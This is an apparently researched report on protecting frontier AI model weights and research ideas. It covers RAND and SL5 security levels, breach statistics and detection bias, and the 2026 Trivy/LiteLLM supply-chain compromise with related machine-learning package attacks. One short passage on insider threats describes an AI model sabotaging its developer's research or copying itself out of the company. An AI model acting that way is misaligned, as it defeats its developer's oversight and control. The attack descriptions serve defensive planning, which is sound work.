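Participants at the 2026 workshop on protecting ideas were similarly split. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some from traditional cybersecurity doubted whether soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms were necessary or worth the cost, while those from intelligence mostly considered them essential against states. The intelligence participants may know of attacks that the others have never seen, or they may just be used to working in such rooms.

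### A standard for the highest level

RAND intends its lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The SL5 Task Force, whose members include security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists, has begun to write a standard for the top level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the group's first draft in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to enable American AI companies to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so.

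The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families, including 11 controls on protecting systems and communications and nine on supply chains. They come from a catalogue by the American standards agency NIST that many high-security organisations already use, and the draft states only what SL5 would add or change. Thiergart and colleagues began with the measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings, a vetted workforce, and security features that must be added to AI chips before the manufacturer finalises the design. Many other controls that SL5 needs are therefore still missing.

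RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before spending heavily on the next, but it makes an exception for measures that take a long time to put in place when a company must climb several levels within a few years. The task force is planning for that exception. It wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect such systems to be more valuable for doing research than as products, and they think rival states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage them.

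The design centres on an isolated enclave for the weights, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave it. At one megabit per second, for example, a terabyte would take about three months to copy out. The draft does not yet specify a limit. The authors do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and they doubt that current methods can reliably detect poisoned data from a skilled attacker. As drafted, a company's own security chief would certify its facilities, and the authors ask how much assurance that would give.

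### Levels for ideas

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They kept the five categories of attacker and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Of their 44 attack vectors, six are new, and most of those work because people can see, hear and repeat ideas. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into a revealing conversation, and former employees taking their knowledge elsewhere.

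The main defence is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only the part of the work they need. In the scheme of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, this is an informal habit at ISL2 and a formal system of named compartments at ISL3. Encryption separates the compartments at ISL4, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

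Compartments hinder researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, argued that the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would make AI companies too unproductive. She also considered American security clearances too slow for the industry and doubted that engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The two projects therefore agree that top-level protection requires great changes, but may disagree about which changes a company could survive.

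### Insiders and other poor fits

Insiders are the clearest example of attackers that a single scale ranks badly. A disgruntled researcher may have no hacking skill and no budget, but he already has access that a foreign agency would have to work for. RAND places him in OC3 with crime syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same, although it admits that the necessary measures only partly overlap. SL3 includes both sets of measures, so a company worried about only one of these threats still pays for defences against both.

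A company at SL2 has no planned defence against its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious danger. That is a good reason to adopt some SL3 measures, especially limits on who can read the weights, before completing everything else at SL2.

OC3 mixes different kinds of attacker, and its score for each vector reflects whichever kind is best at it. Gaining wider permissions scores 5 and finding individual zero-days scores 4, but an employee may be best placed to do the first and a criminal group the second. The OC3 column therefore describes a composite attacker, who is more dangerous than most real ones unless a criminal group recruits an insider.

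Thiergart and colleagues add another kind of insider, an AI model that works against its developer by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. Headcount, time and budget are poor measures of such an attacker. They expect defences against states to help a great deal against it, and their first draft has no measures specifically for this threat.

RAND's levels also cover only theft. The 38 vectors leave out poisoned training data, and RAND did not assess protection against sabotage or outages. A gang that locks a cluster for ransom or hijacks its processors may never try to steal the weights, so a high security level is only partial evidence of protection against opportunistic attackers. The task force's SL5 draft covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy, and research code as well as weights, so a company could conceivably meet RAND's SL5 benchmark but not the task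 force's.

### Do the levels add up?

A company's real security level is closer to that of its weakest route to the weights than to the average of all its measures. RAND points out that different attack vectors can be independent routes to the weights, so strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. A company might have almost every measure on the SL4 list and still have its weights stolen through a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server.

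The last step, from SL4 to SL5, may also require a developer whose income depends on its best model to change its business. Under the SL5 draft, the protected network has no connection to outside networks and nothing on it is open to the public. A developer could use a model there for its own research, but could not sell access to it from that network. RAND noted in 2024 that serving customers at SL5 would need further research, and Thiergart asked in *Security* whether a model could continue to answer queries at all.

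### Scores that go out of date

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND put an asterisk beside the vectors it thought might change very quickly, which were social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not put one beside finding zero-days, which scored 1 for amateurs. A year later, Thiergart reported in *Security* that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

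The scores for supply-chain attacks may have shifted too. In 2024, corrupting the outside code that a company builds into its own software scored 1 for OC1. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later consulted rated software supply-chain compromises as feasible for every category, including OC1. Some of the difference may come from the method. The later study concerned ideas instead of weights, and it pooled yes-or-no answers from 20 experts and converted them to a five-point scale. A score of 3 could therefore reflect divided opinion, whereas in the earlier table it meant a 40 to 60 percent chance of success.

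The definitions do not change as attackers improve, because RAND defines an operation by its people, time and money. OC1 remains one person with a few days and $1,000. If better tools let that person do what once took a professional several weeks, stopping OC1 will require some measures that used to belong to SL2. A company that met the SL2 benchmark in 2024 and has not changed its security since may no longer stop the operations that SL2 is meant to thwart.

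## What do breach statistics show about the two kinds of attack?

Unlike RAND's scores, which come from expert judgement, breach statistics come from investigated cases. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries. Almost a hundred contributors supply the data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if data reached someone who had no right to it, so failed attacks and plain outages don't qualify.

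The cases date from November 2024 to October 2025. They describe attackers as they were before the AI models of 2026 came out.

### How attackers got in

Software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in. Attackers started with a flaw in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier. (These shares leave out employees' mistakes and misuse of access.)

Accounts of the report differ on stolen credentials because Verizon gives several figures. Credential abuse was the first step in 13 percent of breaches. It would have been 16 percent under the previous year's method, but Verizon now tracks pretexting as a separate way in. In pretexting, the attacker deceives someone in a live conversation, for instance by posing as the help desk. Credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39 percent of breaches. This last figure is the most useful to defenders because they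 can stop an intrusion at a later step as well as at the first.

Many of the flaws had been known for some time. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and Verizon checked how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with them. In 2025 the organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Part of the reason is that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. Attackers exploit nearly half of the active flaws on the list almost every day, and four-fifths of these frequently exploited flaws were publicly registered before 2024. An attacker who will accept any victim can therefore succeed with old exploits.

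Third parties played a part in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent. Verizon's category includes suppliers who hold the victim's data or have a connection into its network, but also any flaw in a product that the victim bought and runs itself. It would also cover tampered copies of shared software such as LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. A breach through a firewall that the victim failed to patch can count under both software flaws and third parties, so the 48 percent includes breaches that did not begin with a break-in at a supplier.

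None of these figures separates opportunistic attacks from targeted ones. A criminal scanning the whole internet and a spy interested in one company may use the same flaw in the same firewall.

### When Verizon counted targets of opportunity

Verizon used to publish what share of breach victims were "targets of opportunity", hit by opportunistic attacks, and what share were "targets of choice", hit by targeted ones. Security Magazine reported that 79 percent were targets of opportunity in the 2012 edition, down from 83 percent the year before. F5 DevCentral's *Targets of Opportunity* gives 75 percent for the 2013 edition. The three editions covered breaches from 2010 to 2012.

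Some of that fall may come from a change in who supplied the cases, if Verizon's earlier editions missed espionage that was already happening. The 2013 edition drew on 18 outside organisations, the most up to that point, and was the first to include data on espionage by state-affiliated attackers. Such espionage made up 20 percent of its 621 breaches, according to Missouri State University's *One in five data breaches are the result of cyber espionage* (2013).

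The older figures also show that targeted attacks need not come from states. At most 21 percent of victims in the 2012 edition were targets of choice, and that edition had no data on state espionage. It did include many activists, and the company titled its press release *2011 Was the Year of the 'Hacktivist'* (Verizon, 2012). People who hack for a political cause usually choose their victims.

The 2026 edition has no such split, and it is unclear why Verizon dropped it. Classifying attacks this way is difficult partly because it depends on the attacker's intent. A server's logs may show that someone exploited a flaw, but they seldom show whether the attacker was looking for that company. For the figures to be consistent, almost a hundred contributors would also have to guess intent in the same way.

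The closest equivalent in the 2026 edition is a passage on small and medium-sized businesses, which made up about 96 percent of the ransomware victims whose size Verizon knew. Verizon calls many of these attacks opportunistic. The gangs searched broadly for victims, who had in common a leaked password or an unpatched device at the edge of the network. Ransomware appeared in 48 percent of all breaches in the report, so opportunistic attacks must account for a good part of the total, though nobody can calculate a figure from this that is comparable with the old 75 percent.

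### How many breaches involve states

Verizon now classifies attackers by who they are and what they want. Most are organised criminals after money. State-affiliated attackers took part in about 14 percent of breaches, and espionage was a motive in 13 percent.

The state share has risen and fallen over the years without a clear trend. Security Magazine's *Nation States Perpetrate 23 Percent of Cyberattacks* (2019) gives 19 percent for the 2017 edition, 12 percent for 2018 and 23 percent for 2019. States seem unlikely to have nearly doubled their efforts in a single year. The share also depends on how many breaches others commit. For example, if states commit 14 breaches and criminals commit 86, the state share is 14 percent. If criminals then commit only 43, it rises to about 25 percent with no increase in state attacks. Collection methods also affect the share. For the 2026 edition, Verizon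 expanded its bulk collection of data from well-known extortion and espionage campaigns, which can add many similar cases at once.

The average hides enormous differences between victims:

| Victims | Breaches with an espionage motive |
|---|---|
| Utilities | 71% |
| Organisations in Asia and the Pacific | 36% |
| Public administration | 33% |
| Organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 27% |
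| Information companies | 16% |
| Manufacturers | 15% |
| Professional services | 5% |
| Organisations in North America | 3% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% |

A frontier developer in California falls into at least two of these rows, North American organisations (3 percent) and information companies (16 percent). Neither figure is a good estimate for it, since few organisations in either group have anything that a government wants as much as frontier weights. Verizon also warns that regional differences partly reflect where its contributors work. Even so, espionage can be the most common motive in breaches of one kind of organisation, as it is for utilities, while being rare overall.

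State affiliation doesn't imply a targeted attack either. North Korea places IT workers in remote jobs abroad under stolen identities, mostly to earn wages for the regime. Verizon roughly estimates that there are a few thousand of them, and they work in very different industries. Other researchers have seen them move towards AI jobs because those pay well. An AI company could therefore hire one of these workers even if North Korea had not targeted the company for its models. The worker would still have an employee's access, and the regime could change his instructions.

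### What incident responders find

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The sample probably leans towards serious cases, because companies seldom hire outside investigators for a minor infection. High-tech firms accounted for 17 percent of the investigations, more than any other industry.

Mandiant says its figures cover "targeted attack activity", but it uses the term more loosely than Verizon once did. The cases include ransomware attacks in which the gang got its access from another group that infects as many organisations as it can.

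| | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| First way in: a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| First way in: stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| First way in: phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| First way in: live deception | 6% | 11% (by voice) |
| Espionage | 13% of breaches | 16% of attacking groups |

The two samples agree closely on software flaws. Their espionage figures are similar but measure different things. Mandiant counts groups, so a gang with fifty victims counts the same as a spy agency with one. Mandiant also could not determine the motive of 37 percent of the groups, whereas Verizon leaves unknown cases out of its percentages. Excluding those groups would raise Mandiant's espionage share from 16 to 25 percent. Mandiant reported a share of 8 percent the year before, so its figures also vary considerably from year to year.

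Zero-days are often taken as the mark of a state. Mandiant's cases don't support this. Its three most frequently exploited flaws, all in business software that faces the internet, were zero-days when attackers began to use them:

- A criminal group, probably one known as FIN11, used a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite to steal companies' documents, then sent extortion emails weeks later. Verizon puts the number of victims above 100.
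- At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver before SAP released a patch in April 2025. Six more joined in afterwards, including several suspected Chinese espionage groups.
- At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint before the patch and three more after it. Suspected Chinese spies used it to establish a foothold, while a criminal group used it to install ransomware.

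Criminals in the Oracle case used a zero-day against everyone who ran the software, while suspected spies in the SAP case used a flaw that already had a patch. How an attacker got in is therefore a poor guide to who they were or how they chose the victim, so the 31 or 32 percent is not a measure of opportunistic attacks.

Zero-days do limit what patching can achieve. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that exploitation of a flaw now begins on average seven days before its patch appears. A few flaws exploited long before they were patched can pull this average down, so it doesn't show that most exploitation starts before the patch. But a company that patches on the first day would still have been exposed to the earliest attackers. One that takes 43 days, the median Verizon reports, is also exposed to attackers who start later.

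In 30 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the gang entered through a foothold that another group had already established. Kutscher reports that the median time between the first break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools straight away. Verizon found that brokers typically ask about $700 for access to an ordinary account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. An attacker targeting a particular AI company could therefore get in cheaply if a broker had a working login. The hand-offs Mandiant describes mostly led to ransomware, so they are evidence that the market exists, but not that spies commonly buy from it.

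### Intrusions that nobody counts

A ransomware gang has to tell its victim about the break-in to get paid. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Spies want to avoid discovery altogether, and the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days, compared with nine days for ransomware and 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases.

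The true median is probably longer than 122 days, because that figure covers only the espionage that somebody eventually found. Kutscher reports that intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. They installed it on network appliances that cannot run ordinary security software. An intrusion that long will probably be found too late to appear in the annual report on the year it began.

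Long intrusions are also often missing from the figures on how attackers get in. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover a year-old intrusion, the evidence of how it began is gone. Mandiant's figure of 32 percent for software flaws covers only investigations in which it could identify the way in. The typical espionage case outlasts the logs, so these figures probably under-represent spies' methods.

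Companies have become better at noticing intruders. In Verizon's 2012 breach report, outsiders discovered 92 percent of breaches. In 2025, Mandiant's clients discovered 52 percent of breaches themselves. In another third, the police, a security firm or some other outsider told them, which can happen only if someone else has spotted the attacker.

Other cases are missing because they are kept secret. RAND warned, based on what its national security experts said about unpublished attacks, that detected operations understate what advanced attackers do. Verizon also acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to enter its data.

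A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 95 of every 100 intrusions are opportunistic and five are the work of states. Victims detect 80 percent of the opportunistic ones but only 20 percent of the others:

- Opportunistic intrusions on record: 95 × 0.8 = 76
- State intrusions on record: 5 × 0.2 = 1
- State share of the record: 1 / 77 ≈ 1.3 percent

States are responsible for one intrusion in 20 but appear as about one in 77. The error depends only on the ratio between the two detection rates. If dₛ is the chance of detecting a state intrusion and dₒ the chance of detecting an opportunistic one, then

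recorded odds = true odds × (dₛ / dₒ)

In the example, there is actually 1 state intrusion for every 19 opportunistic ones (5 to 95). Victims detect state intrusions at a quarter of the rate for opportunistic ones, so the record shows 1 for every 76. If victims detected 40 percent of opportunistic intrusions and 10 percent of state intrusions, the record would contain half as many intrusions, but the state share would still be 1.3 percent.

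Running the formula backwards gives an estimate of the true state share from Verizon's 14 percent. For simplicity, this treats everything else in Verizon's data as opportunistic. If victims detect state intrusions as often as the rest, the true share is also 14 percent. If they detect them half as often, it is about 25 percent, and if a quarter as often, about 39 percent.

The statistics cannot settle which of these is right, because finding the ratio would require a count of undetected intrusions. Ransomware may be over-represented because there are so many samples of it, as Verizon admits, but bulk collection from espionage campaigns may have the opposite effect. It is reasonable to treat 14 percent as more likely too low than too high, but the undetected cases don't justify choosing just any figure.

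### What a share leaves out

Even a complete record of breaches would not show how likely a company is to suffer one. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against the common mistake of reading ransomware's 48 percent share of breaches as an organisation's chance of suffering a ransomware attack. A case enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed, and the details reached a contributor, so the percentage excludes all the organisations that kept their attackers out.

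The same reasoning applies to state attacks. Two companies might each face a 2 percent chance a year of a breach by a state. The first also has an 18 percent chance of a criminal breach, while the second has cut that chance to 2 percent by patching quickly and securing its logins. States would account for a tenth of the first company's expected breaches and half of the second's, even though both companies face the same risk from states. A developer that takes a low state share to mean a low risk from states has made Martin-Vegue's mistake.

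Frontier developers are also too few to visibly change the percentages in Verizon's report. The data are anonymous, so an outsider cannot check whether any of these companies is among the victims. If the data included six of them, each with one breach in which its best model was stolen, those breaches would make up about 0.03 percent of the total.

The percentages also give every breach the same weight. The median ransom payment in Verizon's 2025 data was $139,875. In the same year, a ransomware attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks and affected about 5,000 other organisations, at an estimated cost of £1.9 billion. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM studied 602 organisations and found an average cost of $6 million per breach. The estimate for the Jaguar Land Rover attack is more than 400 times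 that average, though the comparison is loose because the estimate includes losses to other firms.

Ranking threats by frequency can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by severity. If 99 breaches cost $1 million each and one costs $900 million, that one accounts for 1 percent of the breaches and 90 percent of the losses. A planner needs both the frequency and the severity of each threat, because the company has to reduce their product, the expected loss. An expensive breach need not be the work of a state, since criminals caused the carmaker's.

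The harm from stolen weights would be hard to capture in any of these cost figures. A carmaker that cannot build cars can count its lost sales, but a developer whose weights have been copied still has its own copy and can keep serving customers, perhaps without knowing about the theft. Much of the harm that RAND feared would fall on people outside the company, and no breach survey would link their losses to the theft.

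## How do compromises of shared machine-learning software reach AI companies?

AI companies write only part of the software they run and download much of the rest, mostly as open-source packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python. Many packages depend on others, which the installer fetches at the same time. An attacker who alters one popular package can therefore reach every organisation that installs it, knowingly or not. Verizon counts such cases among the 48 percent of breaches that involve a third party. In March 2026, criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. One of the companies affected supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

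### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Developers run Trivy in their build systems to check new software for known flaws. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, a scanner needs read access to almost everything in its environment, including passwords and keys, so an attacker who controls the scanner gets the same access.

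In late February, an intruder exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's build system and stole a privileged access token. Aqua announced the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days rather than all at once. According to Aqua, the intruder could have used a token that still worked to copy the replacements (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*).

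On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also took over an add-on that runs Trivy automatically in many projects' builds, and pointed 76 of the add-on's 77 version labels at malicious code. Build systems that fetched a version they had used before now received the malicious one. The genuine scan still ran after the malicious code and produced normal results.

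LiteLLM's build system installed a malicious copy of the scanner Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how they lost control of their releases as a result. Their build system had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so it installed the newest version. Every step of the build ran in the same environment, where the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps, including long-lived keys for publishing new versions of LiteLLM on PyPI.

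At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM, followed 13 minutes later by version 1.82.8. They uploaded both directly to PyPI, so the change did not appear in LiteLLM's public source code. In the first version, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The second version added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM.

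### What the malware took

According to Trend Micro, the malware searched for more than 50 kinds of secrets. These included cloud keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, the SSH keys that let one machine log into another, and the keys customers use to access paid models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's.

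Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many computers, and AI companies often use it to train and serve models. On machines that belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, the malware also tried to start a program with full privileges on every machine in the cluster and install a backdoor there. The backdoor checked every 50 minutes for new programs to run. A company could therefore lose control of a whole cluster because one machine had installed the package.

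A bug in the attackers' code exposed the attack. The code started so many copies of itself that machines crashed, and Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, traced the fault to LiteLLM. It had been installed automatically because a plugin he was testing for the code editor Cursor depended on it. FutureSearch later examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88 percent would have accepted the malicious versions.

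According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions did not reach users of its cloud service or its official Docker image, a ready-packaged copy of the program with its dependencies fixed at specific versions.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's download figures fit the longer period better. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. At the normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, all versions of LiteLLM together would have been installed about 68,000 times in 40 minutes. The number of victims is lower than the number of downloads because a single build system may download the same package many times a day.

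### How many organisations were exposed?

In August 2026, several security firms analysed a collection of files that the attackers had captured. The Hacker News (2026) describes CloudSEK's analysis, and InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes Hudson Rock's. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) contains a third, and Corgea (2026) reports a fourth by StepSecurity.

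| Firm | Organisations | How it reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| CloudSEK | More than 2,500 | Matched about 434,000 captured files to their owners by identifiers from the build systems, checked the match against the logs, and withheld a result if the two disagreed |
| Hudson Rock | 2,488 company domains | Matched 118,829 captures from build machines, trusting server addresses over developers' email addresses |
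| SOCRadar | 2,188 | Analysed the records individually, including when each organisation first appeared |
| StepSecurity | 2,186 | Counted organisations and 78,330 secrets for 19 to 24 March |

The lower pair of totals probably explains why some headlines mentioned 2,100 organisations and others 2,500. SOCRadar attributes the gap to differences in which records identify an owner. The firms appear to have worked from the same stolen files, so the four similar totals do not independently confirm one another.

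None of the totals is a count of victims. A match means that a captured file probably came from an organisation's systems, but it doesn't show that anyone used the credentials inside. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the figure of 434,000 counts captured files and thefts of data, several of which can come from one build pipeline. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* instead treats it as the number of pipelines.

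The totals may also leave organisations out, because Hudson Rock could attribute only 27 percent of the files it examined. Many of the others contain passwords and cloud keys but no company name, so the affected organisations may not know that they need to replace those credentials.

Of the 2,188 organisations in SOCRadar's data, 2,085 (95 percent) had lost data before 24 March, when the malicious versions of LiteLLM came out. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release. The other 103 first appeared on 24 March itself, and Trivy may have exposed some of those too.

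The AI package, LiteLLM, was the last stage of a general attack on software developers. Most of the organisations in the "LiteLLM breach" were exposed through Trivy, a security scanner, and companies of every kind use such scanners. However, LiteLLM probably harmed more than 103 organisations, since some that had already lost data through Trivy may also have installed LiteLLM. The files also come mainly from build systems, so they may under-represent laptops and servers.

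### What happened to AI developers and their suppliers

Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. The group published samples that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

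The contractors' losses are better documented. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions over a breach that exposed biometric data and screenshots of people's computers. One class action covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

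The AI developers' losses are less certain. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed their training methods, and that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* adds that OpenAI continued its existing projects while it checked whether its training data had leaked. Mercor had not confirmed the full extent of the breach. Meta's decision shows that it took the risk seriously, but a customer would reasonably suspend work before knowing what had been stolen.

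The attack passed from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor, so Mercor's customers could be at risk without having installed either package. If training methods did leak, the AI developers' own defences would have made little difference.

Some large technology companies also appear directly in the stolen files. SOCRadar lists Nvidia with 153 exposed secrets and Amazon Web Services with 19, both with high confidence. X Corp, which is in the same group as the developer of the Grok models, has 3,459, but SOCRadar notes that a record with that many secrets is based on only six files. A single file that lists every setting on a machine can produce a large count without giving a thief much access.

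SOCRadar also found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations. These keys belong to OpenAI's customers. A thief could use them to run OpenAI's models at a customer's expense, but not to access the weights.

### How a mass attack acquires a target

TeamPCP probably had no particular interest in Mercor when it altered Trivy. Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. The malware copied secrets from whatever machine it ran on, and people could decide later which secrets to use.

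The first such decision may have been to attack LiteLLM. CloudSEK's statement that TeamPCP never targeted LiteLLM directly is true only of the break-in, in which LiteLLM's build system installed the malicious scanner automatically. The attackers then wrote code to fit LiteLLM's proxy server and, at most a day before the release, registered a web address that imitated its name. By then they had evidently found LiteLLM's publishing key among the stolen secrets and realized how they could use it, which means they chose LiteLLM as a target sometime between 19 and 24 March.

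Attackers can automate this choice as well. Trend Micro describes a TeamPCP worm that stole publishing keys for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, listed every package that each key could alter, and published malicious versions of them. It infected 28 packages in under a minute. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, quotes a description of the method as a cycle in which each poisoned tool yields the credentials for poisoning others. The cycle grows as long as each poisoned package leads to more than one other on average.

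Mercor, for example, was chosen later, by someone looking for a company to extort. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got Mercor's data. Nolan cites researchers at the security firm Wiz who believe that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups, which would explain it. SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram offering for sale more than 150 gigabytes of compressed data stolen in several stages of the campaign. It also reports that the security firm Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP.

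Sorting the files takes little work because most contain details that identify their source. A build system records the address of the company's server, the name of the project and often the email address of the developer who started the job. CloudSEK and Hudson Rock used these details to identify the victims, and a thief can use them to search for an AI company. The thief can look for valuable victims after breaking into all of their systems, whereas Herley's targeted attacker had to find an outward sign of which victims were valuable before spending money on them.

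Access to a frontier developer could sell for much more than ordinary access. Verizon found that brokers typically ask $700 for ordinary access, so access to 2,500 organisations would bring in $1.75 million. If one of them were a frontier developer and a buyer would pay $1 million for its credentials, those credentials would be worth more than half as much as access to all the others combined. A seller therefore has good reason to check whether the list includes a frontier developer.

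An attacker who would accept any of several AI companies also has better odds than one who wants a particular company. If a campaign exposes a tenth of all companies, a given developer has a 10 percent chance of being among them. The chance that at least one of six developers is exposed is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁶ ≈ 47 percent

if their exposures are independent. Developers that use the same packages are likelier to be exposed together, which lowers this figure but raises the chance that several lose credentials at once.

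The buyers that SOCRadar describes are ransomware criminals. An intelligence agency could buy the same files, or take them from the thieves, and skip the first step of an intrusion. Stolen keys work until their owners revoke them, so the agency would have plenty of time to use them. According to The Hacker News, the FBI warned in July 2026 that criminals were likely to use the credentials long after the original theft. TechRadar reported that some still worked nearly five months later.

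### Other compromises of machine-learning software

The first of several earlier cases involved PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a component of PyTorch's nightly versions, which are daily test releases. Installation software downloaded the copy on PyPI instead of the genuine one on PyTorch's own server. The PyTorch team warned that Linux users who had installed a nightly version between 25 and 30 December had run a program that copied files from their home directories, including SSH keys. The stable releases were unaffected. A person who claimed responsibility described it as security research, but the program took far more data than was needed to show that the method worked.

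In December 2024, attackers altered Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. They exploited a weakness in its build workflow, much as the Trivy intruder did, and released versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The maintainers removed these versions, but within days the attackers published two more. They used a PyPI token that nobody had revoked, a mistake similar to the one Aqua made 15 months later.

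Ray is a framework that spreads AI work across a cluster. By default, anyone who could reach its job interface could run programs on the cluster without logging in. Its developer, Anyscale, considered this a design decision and expected users to keep their clusters on a trusted network. Many did not, so attackers could break in without tampering with Ray itself. The security firm Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been breaking into exposed clusters for at least seven months, mining cryptocurrency and collecting passwords and access tokens.

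TeamPCP's later attacks came closer to frontier developers. SOCRadar's list of the campaign's waves includes the French developer Mistral AI, alongside general tools such as a program from the password manager Bitwarden. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) names OpenAI as one of thousands of companies that the group's attacks hit. In May 2026, someone published the source code for the third version of Shai-Hulud, the group's worm, so other criminals can now adapt it.

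Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, in August. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that police consider them main participants who were paid in cryptocurrency. The allegations are unproven, but they suggest that TeamPCP works for money.

LiteLLM suffered a second compromise in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used stolen GitHub tokens to submit malicious packages and approve them. An approval step gives little protection if attackers hold the approver's credentials. This time the hackers also distributed malicious Docker packages, whereas the official Docker image had been safe in March.

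| Case | Was AI the target? | Who chose the victims, and when? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026 | Not at first. TeamPCP turned to LiteLLM after stealing its publishing key | Nobody chose the first victims, who had installed the software. Extortionists could choose among them afterwards |
| PyTorch, 2022 | Yes, in that the attacker copied the name of a PyTorch component | Nobody. Anyone who installed a nightly version on Linux in those days was a victim, and no later selection is known |
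| Ultralytics, 2024 | The library was an AI product, but the aim was to use its users' processors | Nobody. Mining pays on any machine, so the attackers had no need to select |
| Ray, reported 2024 | Partly. AI clusters have powerful processors and useful credentials | The attackers, before breaking in, by searching for exposed clusters |
| TeamPCP's later waves, 2026 | AI companies were victims alongside makers of general developer tools | Stolen credentials determined which packages the group could alter next, and it could then select among the users |

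In most of these cases, a company became a victim because of what it had installed or left exposed. The attackers were interested in AI at most for its popular packages, powerful processors or keys. Any of these attacks could have affected a frontier developer without targeting it.

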